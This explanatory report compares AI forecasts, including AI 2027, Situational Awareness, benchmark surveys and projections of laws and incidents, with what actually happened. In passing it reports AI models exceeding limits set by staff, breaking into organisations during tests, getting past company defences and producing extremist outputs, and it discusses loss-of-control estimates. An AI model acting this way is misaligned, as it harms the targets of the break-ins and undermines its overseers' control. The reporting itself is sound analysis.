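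Other forecasters also missed the coding score. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81 per cent, according to AI Futures Project. They predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, while AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was close. These comparisons cover different dates and companies, but they suggest that the scenario's forecasts were at least as accurate as an ordinary survey's.

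The coding benchmark was also flawed. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, just below the forecast.

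The independent tracker of 53 predictions covers more of the scenario. In April 2026 it listed 14 (26 per cent) as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind and 13 as "emerging". Its headline figure of 51 per cent combines the first three groups, but a prediction that is on track may still fail.

FutureSearch's reviewer found it hard to measure the accuracy of a story, so he compared passages from the scenario with news reports instead of counting anything. He found "an unnerving number of parallels", but some are loose. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. He matched this with the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the decision. Both events involve politics and safety, but the actor, the action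 and the target all differ. A reader of the scenario in 2025 would not have known to expect a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

FutureSearch's forecasters had worked on the timeline forecasts published with AI 2027 and were the most cautious group. The reviewer moved his forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers by only a year, from 2032 to 2031, so even he did not treat the parallels as strong evidence about the timing of the later stages.

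### Did the events come in the right order?

*AI 2027 vs. Reality* partly supports the tracker's finding that risks arrived before the capabilities meant to produce them. It reports that safety problems came 12 to 18 months early and the public and political response is more than a year late. But it considers capabilities roughly on track, whereas the tracker's summary describes most of them as behind.

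If the risks did appear before the AI capabilities that were supposed to cause them, the scenario has a more serious fault than getting the pace wrong. A pace multiplier can't correct it, because stretching all the dates by the same factor leaves the order of events unchanged. Either the risks had some other cause, or AI less capable than the scenario described was enough to cause them.

The second explanation fits Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's testers said the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not first need AI that could take over its research to produce those skills.

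But whether Mythos was early depends on which passage of the scenario it is compared with. The tracker compares it with Agent-2, a fictional model from early 2027, and lists it as about a year early. FutureSearch also quotes the scenario's late-2025 section, where an earlier model, Agent-1, becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. Compared with Agent-1, Mythos was several months late.

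Grading a scenario partway through can also bias the results. In April 2026, a grader could mark an event due in January 2027 as early if it had already happened, but could not yet mark it as late. By then, the grader could mark a benchmark score due in 2025 as early or late. If a scenario puts most of its security and political events later than its benchmark scores, those events will tend to look early, even if its timing errors were the same for both.

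The tracker's author later narrowed the claim that capabilities were late. He said some headline benchmark and revenue results were broadly on time, and his doubts were mainly about getting from good test scores to AI that can do long projects reliably and speed up AI research.

Some security and political developments have also lagged behind the predictions. AI Futures Project says its largest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it used, though it wonders whether that survey was a poor measure. In the scenario, the leading company was also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably fell short of this, because their own AI agents could still get past their defences.

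The evidence supports the narrower claim that dangerous hacking ability arrived before AI had greatly accelerated AI research. Anyone who planned to worry about hacking only after seeing that acceleration would have waited too long.

### Situational Awareness after two years

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The essay is more an argument than a dated story, but it also describes a linked series of events: larger data centres, automated AI researchers, a government project and superintelligence.

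*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*. Three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too distant to grade.

The successful predictions were that AI would outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that investment would rise towards a trillion dollars, and that effective computing power would grow about tenfold a year. Half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) was expected to come from more computing and half from better algorithms. An earlier audit found the growth rate "roughly supported", but individual models were up to three times above or below the trend. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of three is about six months of growth, so a forecast of a particular release date based on the correct trend could still be wrong by that much.

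The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fall behind and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. According to the scorecard, the best open models are only three to six months behind. One reader thought "wrong" was too harsh, since investors are still putting a lot of money into the private companies. The grader replied that the essay's wording justified the verdict, but agreed that the margin was not huge.

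This mistake affects later steps of the argument. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to protect AI companies' secrets because he thought those secrets would decide which country led. If a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy achieves less and the case for a government AI project is weaker. The project is still listed as open on the scorecard because its deadline is 2027 or 2028, but a forecaster should now consider it less likely than Aschenbrenner did, unless there are other reasons for the project.

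Revenue is another example of how quickly a grade can go out of date. The scorecard lists AI revenue as well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year, based on spring reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

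The grader, who used an AI model for much of the research, also stated in advance what would change each verdict. For open models, the verdict returns to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row. Such rules make it harder to change the criteria later, but they don't help with claims too vague to grade. The grader acknowledges in the scorecard that concrete predictions are the easiest to assess, so any such exercise tests numerical predictions more than strategic ones.

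### Can the graders be trusted?

Kokotajlo assessed his own 2021 scenario, and AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027. Some of the outside assessors also have connections to the forecasters. Lifland commented on Spicer's scores, and FutureSearch contributed to AI 2027's forecasts.

There is little sign that AI Futures Project scored the predictions too generously. Its estimate that progress ran at 0.65 times the predicted pace was less favorable than the result of an independent check in autumn 2025, which found a delay of only weeks. A critic of that check calculated that coding scores had risen by 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3, or 0.67 times the predicted pace.

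The group has more freedom when grading the prose. It judged that a prediction about coding agents was right "in spirit", although people did not use the agents much through Slack or Teams as the text had described. Another prediction was that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The group mentions a "potential counterexample", when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but does not decide whether the prediction failed because users had partly prompted the behaviour.

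### The scenarios people remember

People may remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because it did well, and forget the scenarios that failed. Suppose twenty equally skilled people had each made 35 independent predictions in 2021, each with a 40 per cent chance of coming true. They would get 14 right on average, but the best would typically get about 19, the same as Kokotajlo. Because the predictions in one story share causes, real scores would vary more, and the best of the twenty would probably score even higher.

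Nobody knows how many comparable scenarios there were. Kokotajlo told Collier that such detailed stories are quite rare, which makes luck a weaker explanation for a success. But a single success can't show how accurate such stories usually are.

Some prominent forecasts from the same period did badly. A reader of AI Futures Project's grading mentions Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" forecast, which estimated when AI would match human abilities based on the computing power required. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but her overall estimate was far off because she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent.

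A complete record is the best protection against judging a forecaster only by its best years. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) has a policy of never editing a forecast after publication, and it grades every one about a year later. Of the 59 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2024, 53 per cent were hits. Of the ten from 2025, only two were hits, five were partials and three were misses.

This objection applies less to AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, because both were well known before most of their predictions could be checked, so their successes can't explain why people first noticed them.

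### Easy beginnings and untested endings

AI 2027's early predictions were not very hard to get right. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that people had not considered the scenario's picture of 2025 especially radical, and that even a firm sceptic would probably not have made much larger errors. If a believer and a sceptic both give an event a 90 per cent chance, seeing it happen doesn't help us tell which of them is right.

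Spicer's difficulty marks make *What 2026 Looks Like* look more impressive. Its predictions averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, and 3.37 out of 10 after he multiplied each prediction's correctness mark by its difficulty mark. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 and 2.50 on the same scales, but his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison favours Kokotajlo.

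The most disputed part of AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities, is set in 2027. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts says the scenario is two stories, a fairly normal period until early 2027 and then a huge leap, and that getting the first right is no evidence for the second. The blog had already made a similar point, that people who expect explosive progress make much the same predictions as those who expect slower progress until AI is very advanced.

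Lifland disagrees and thinks there will be plenty of evidence before then, although it may need careful interpretation. Uplift would be an example, because the leap depends on it. If AI companies' research does not speed up as their models improve, the second story becomes doubtful, however accurate the first one was.

Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his 2021 scenario but more technological change. The 2021 scenario involved three transitions, from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 involves large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning while they work, new designs and an explosion in capabilities. He thinks this may make AI 2027 harder to get right.

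Some of the scenario's claims may be impossible to grade even after 2027. Much of it concerns whether the AIs have really adopted the goals their makers intended. Another reader of AI Futures Project's grading points out that nobody can yet measure this the way they measure coding ability, and that a claim about a model sharing its makers' goals can go unchallenged until something goes badly wrong.

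## Which are forecast best: releases, laws or incidents?

A scenario such as AI 2027 combines test scores, company decisions, laws and security failures, so a single grade for the whole scenario averages over very different kinds of event. Separate forecasts of each kind allow a better comparison.

A low Brier score may reflect easy questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.025 for prices on the betting site Polymarket one day before closing. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.15 to 0.20, but on harder questions.

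### What people expected of 2025

Starting in late 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

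| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

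On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 40 points.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. In December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this already beat the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI says the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The group's near-perfect forecast of 40 per cent therefore seems to be partly the result of these two errors cancelling out.

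Forecasters were furthest off on hacking. Only a few dozen explained their forecasts, but many of those expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and they were wrong about what companies would publish.

More than a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 per cent of these ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80. The share varied from 70 per cent on Cybench to 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and five outcomes are too few to prove that the participants were well calibrated.

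### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The same people were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of their 80 per cent confidence ranges included that figure.

Part of the error came from the starting figure. The AI Digest gave participants a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year closer to $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the corrected figure would give $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains only about a fifth of the gap, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

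Skill at the other questions didn't prevent this mistake. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 and forecast about $17 billion.

Public concern, by contrast, rose less than the median participant expected. The median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 per cent. The result was about 0.6 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

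The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 per cent that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and 30 per cent that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, although three questions are a very small test.

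A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its safety policy in April 2025. Forecasters who predict one organisation's decisions always face this risk, since the organisation can change the rules the question depends on.

### Too slow or too fast?

The AI Digest's participants expected fast progress before they answered. Other groups had lower expectations, and their benchmark forecasts were generally too low.

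In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to four AI results that later happened, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

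These forecasters were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about carbon removal. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median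 expert expected.

That error is smaller than it sounds because, as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and four earlier models had already solved three between them. On a set this small, solving three more problems raises a model's score by 20 points.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had occurred within three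 weeks.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever a company leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

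Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Even so, in August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent a year before that date and 94 per cent by September 2026. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he had set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected scores to rise by equal numbers of points, but at the low end of a benchmark, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent may be followed by a rise to 40 rather than 30.

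Todd's conclusion differs from Jessica Taylor's in *2025 in AI predictions*, but the two are compatible. Taylor collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's abilities, including Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. She acknowledges a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year are more likely to expect striking progress. A panel reduces this problem by asking all its members the same question, including those who expect little to happen. Taylor's sample contains many company leaders and enthusiasts, and Todd also found that these groups predicted progress too soon.

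The direction of error has also changed over time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Two years later forecasters were underestimating revenue by half, so a fixed correction based on the earlier results would have made the revenue forecasts worse.

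### Milestones that arrive decades early

The date of a single achievement is harder to forecast than a benchmark score. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which could take years, the median estimate was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

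The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had less reason to be surprised. Their median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but nobody relying on it would have expected one so soon.

AI has also progressed faster on clearly defined tasks than on untidy ones. By August 2026 it was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than Cotra had predicted in January. Several AI systems got perfect scores in the July 2026 Olympiad, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that mathematics was clearly ahead of her forecasts. But she considered logistics only roughly on track. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party unaided, and it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

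### Test scores and real work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters had been predicting the wrong thing. He used data published by OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff gave to AI. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on general benchmark scores were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

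Some of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even if the companies' own staff were ten times as fast, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long.

A constant gap would only delay the predicted progress. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, even a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of a little over two years. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. But that evidence covers only a few months at one company, which had changed its method during the year. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

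Revenue is evidence on the other side, since customers paid far more for AI than forecasters expected. But rising revenue doesn't show that AI can complete long projects alone, because people can pay a lot for a tool that does many short tasks. A forecaster who needs to know when AI will take over a company's research should ask about that research directly, even though there is less data to extrapolate from.

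### A capability can arrive without a release

Forecasts of AI's abilities usually concern the best result from any company, whereas a release date depends on one company, which can cancel the release.

If four companies each have a 60 per cent chance of passing a certain score by December, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 per cent. The probability for any named company is 60 per cent, and for a named product it is lower. Common causes would reduce the 97 per cent figure, but it would stay above 60 per cent.

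OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. It shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within limits set by staff, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Google also shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (October 2026), but it kept updating its Flash models and then announced Gemini 4. A forecaster could therefore have been right that the best AI systems would keep improving and still have been wrong about both releases.

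A model can affect events without being on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) describes the system behind the claimed Millennium Prize solution. An unreleased OpenAI prototype also took part in the Hugging Face break-in. It is therefore safer to forecast separately whether some company has a model with the needed capability and whether that company puts it on sale, and to check which of the two the next event in the chain requires.

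### When the law supplies the date

A forecast of when a law's duties begin can be wrong even after the law has passed, because legislators can change the date in the text. The European Union's AI Act set 2 August 2026 for most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that deadline and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, it replaced a 2027 date with 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

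Anyone who had copied the dates from the original Act would have been wrong by 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. But the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, eight months before the delay became law, which gave forecasters a reason to change their dates.

Forecasts of when legal duties will begin should usually have two peaks. If there is a 60 per cent chance that duties begin on time and a 40 per cent chance that legislators postpone them by 16 months, the average delay is 6.4 months, but the duties are very unlikely to begin around then. A company that planned for the average would be about six months late if the duties began on time and about ten months early if they were postponed.

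A law that postpones some duties can also add others. The Omnibus introduced bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after it came into force. A forecast that the EU would delay its AI rules would have been correct but would not have covered these bans.

American states change the start dates of their AI laws too. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, is due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A forecaster could estimate the chance that New York will postpone its law from how often legislatures have delayed similar ones. But there are very few similar laws, and those that started on time attract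 less attention.

### Will the law pass at all?

The probability that a law will pass depends heavily on how the question is worded. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a question from a 2026 forecasting contest, which asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety "federal statute or executive order" that year. A statute has to get through Congress, whereas an executive order needs only the president's signature. If the chances were 3 per cent for a statute and 40 per cent for an order, and independent, the combined probability would be 42 per cent. Someone who read that as the chance of a new statute would greatly overestimate it. The voluntary accord of September 2026 would not count as either.

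A question can also be easy to forecast because it covers many legislatures. One question in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition that ended in September 2026, was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the development of data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If each of the 50 states and 27 EU countries had an independent 3 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one would. A company planning a data centre in Ohio would learn little from that figure about the risk of restrictions there.

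Prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but in some very important subjects the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

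How reliable a price is also depends on how far away the event is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 327,000 contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, calibration varied with the subject and the time remaining, and the effect of time differed between subjects. A price of 30 cents on an AI law a year away might therefore not mean a 30 per cent chance, even if 30-cent contracts on football matches a day away pay out 30 per cent of the time.

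To score forecasts of AI laws fairly, researchers would need dated probabilities for a complete set of bills, including the many that die in committee without news coverage. Scoring only famous laws would make forecasters who expect regulation look much better than they are.

### Counting incidents

For incidents, a forecaster can try to predict how many will happen in a year without saying which. The usual tool is *Poisson regression*, which assumes that events occur independently at an average rate that may change over time. A simple version is

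expected number in year t = e^(a + bt)

The forecaster chooses the values of a and b that best fit past counts. The expected number then grows by a factor of e^b each year, which is 49 per cent growth if b is 0.4. Where growth suddenly speeds up, the forecaster can add a "hinge", a date after which b is higher.

A January 2026 forecast used this method, with a hinge at 2021, on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. It predicted that recorded incidents in 2030 would be six to 11 times the current level, equivalent to growth of 43 to 62 per cent a year over five years. Deliberate misuse, misinformation and system failures were forecast to grow fastest.

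The forecasters tested the method by using only earlier data to predict incidents from 2022 to 2024. It did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is modest support for a forecast of 2030, because a model that assumes exponential growth will do well whenever growth is fast. The forecast also does not account for new laws or for growth leveling off.

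A bigger problem is that the model counts records, which can increase without any change in harm. Suppose the true number of incidents doubles and the share that people report rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The database will then show a sixfold increase, which is the bottom of the forecast range. A new law requiring companies to report incidents could have this effect within a year. So could a change in the habits of one volunteer, who had compiled about half of the reports in the database.

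Late reports distort the count for the most recent year. If 40 per cent of a year's records have normally arrived by June, a forecaster who sees 120 by then will expect 300 for the full year. But if people have started reporting faster, and 60 per cent have already arrived, the right figure is 200, and the forecaster will mistake faster reporting for a surge.

Incidents also come in clusters, as when criminals use one flaw in a popular model against many victims. If the expected number is 300, a Poisson model gives about a 95 per cent chance of a total between 266 and 334, but clustering makes the true range wider, possibly much wider.

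### From a yearly count to one break-in

Even if we knew exactly how many incidents would happen in a year, we could predict little about a particular one. Suppose we expect 300 incidents next year, and on average one in 300 is an attack that shuts down a hospital network. The expected number of such attacks is one, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. The chance of one in a given month is 8 per cent. If 20 hospital networks are equally exposed, the chance that a given one is hit in that month is about 0.4 per cent.

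The count also doesn't measure severity, since a chatbot that insults a customer and a cyberattack on a power grid each add one to the total. Most incidents are minor, so a forecaster could predict the total well for years without knowing how likely a disaster is.

Forecasts of severe events are also hard to grade. Taylor's collection includes a prediction by the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive in 2025. She judged it likely false. But Brundage was predicting a capability, and a year without such an incident doesn't prove that the capability was missing.

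Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 include a 0.5 per cent chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, meaning that nobody controls the AI systems and even the US military could not destroy them or bring them back under control. The 2026 Hugging Face break-in by AI agents was far less severe, so it can't be used to judge her figure.

The AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy came closer, because an AI system must be good at both hacking and acting alone to break in without help. Participants thought higher ratings were more likely than not, and they were right. But a break-in during testing also requires a company to set up the test badly, and forecasts of what models can do don't include the probability of that mistake.

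Secrecy makes the base rate of incidents hard to estimate, even in hindsight. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A risk estimate made in June from public cases would therefore have relied on too low a count.

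### Which kind comes out best

Forecasters have done best on benchmark scores about a year ahead, though even there the error varies by forecaster. The more specific a question about a law or incident is, such as one that names a particular bill, victim or month, the less the available evidence supports a precise probability.

| What is forecast | What forecasters can usefully say | Typical error | Quality of evidence |
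|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score, one year ahead | Direction and rough size of the rise | About 10 points in the AI Digest survey; much larger for some expert panels | Good, though from few benchmarks |
| Length of real tasks that AI can do | That it is shorter than benchmarks suggest | Benchmark estimates 33 to 41 times too long, on Naam's figures | Limited: two companies, a few months |
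| AI companies' revenue, one year ahead | That it will grow fast | Too low by about half for 2025 | Fair: many forecasters, one main result |
| Release of a named model | Whether the company still plans it | From a short delay to cancellation | Weak: individual cases |
| Start of a law's duties | The legal date and the chance of a postponement | None if the date holds; 12 to 16 months in the EU | Weak: a few cases |
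| Passage of a particular law | A rough probability, updated at each stage | Not established for AI laws | Weak: general market records only |
| Recorded incidents per year | Likely growth, if reporting stays the same | The 2030 forecast's upper end is nearly twice its lower end | Limited: one model, tested on three years |
| Date, victim or severity of one incident | A probability for a broad class of events | Not established | Very weak |

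## Which methods put probabilities on a chain of events?

A forecaster with separate probabilities for an incident, a law and a release still has to combine them. The usual methods all use some form of the chain rule, but they require different inputs and fail in different ways.

### Conditional trees

In a *conditional question*, the forecaster estimates how likely an event is if a condition holds. It usually comes with a second question, about how likely the event is if the condition fails. A *conditional tree* joins several of these pairs. The forecaster chooses the events, puts them in order, gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that chain of events.

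Suppose an incident has a probability of 0.4, and a law has a probability of 0.5 after an incident and 0.1 without one. A company would delay its next release with probability 0.6 after a law and 0.2 without one. These five numbers give the probabilities of the eight possible paths through these three events.

| Incident | Law | Delayed release | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.120 |
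| Yes | Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.080 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.040 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.160 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108 |
| No | No | No | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432 |

The full path, from incident to law to delay, has a probability of 0.12. The four paths that end in a delay have a combined probability of 0.30, so about six in ten delays would happen through one of the other three paths. If the incident occurs, only the paths in the first four rows remain possible, and the probability of a delay rises to 0.40.

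Errors in the individual probabilities change the path's probability much more than the endpoint's. If the forecaster raises each of the three probabilities on the full path by 0.1, to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the path's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.21, or by 75 per cent. The overall probability of a delay rises only from 0.30 to 0.38.

Trees also grow quickly. With n yes-or-no events, a full tree needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is seven for three events and 1,023 for ten. Forecasters have to leave out most possible events, so they need a way to choose which to keep.

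### Choosing the branches

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps the events that would reveal most about the final outcome. It measures this by the *value of information*, the average reduction in uncertainty from learning whether an event happened:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the probability of the final outcome, q is the probability of the earlier event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome if that event does or doesn't happen. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

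H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It equals 1 bit when x is 50 per cent and 0 when the answer is certain.

In the tree above, the uncertainty about a delay is 0.89 bits. Learning whether the incident happened would remove an average of 0.02 bits, or 2 per cent, while learning whether the law passed would remove an average of 0.10 bits, or 11 per cent. A forecaster who has time to research only one of the two questions should choose the law. Learning whether a very unlikely event happened can remove little uncertainty on average, even if the event would change the forecast enormously.

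In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to look for early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would substantially change that person's estimate. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most informative questions. Staff then turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

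Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist of 13 questions. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those. In the survey, people were asked to revise contradictory answers. In the worked tree, for example, someone who gives the incident a probability of 0.6, and a delay following the incident a probability of 0.6, can't put the overall probability of a delay at 0.30, because the route through the incident already contributes 0.36. The superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 yes-or-no combinations of four leading questions, which shows how the answers interact.

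Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The superforecasters' answers implied that learning the outcome would remove 6.3 per cent of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular questions.

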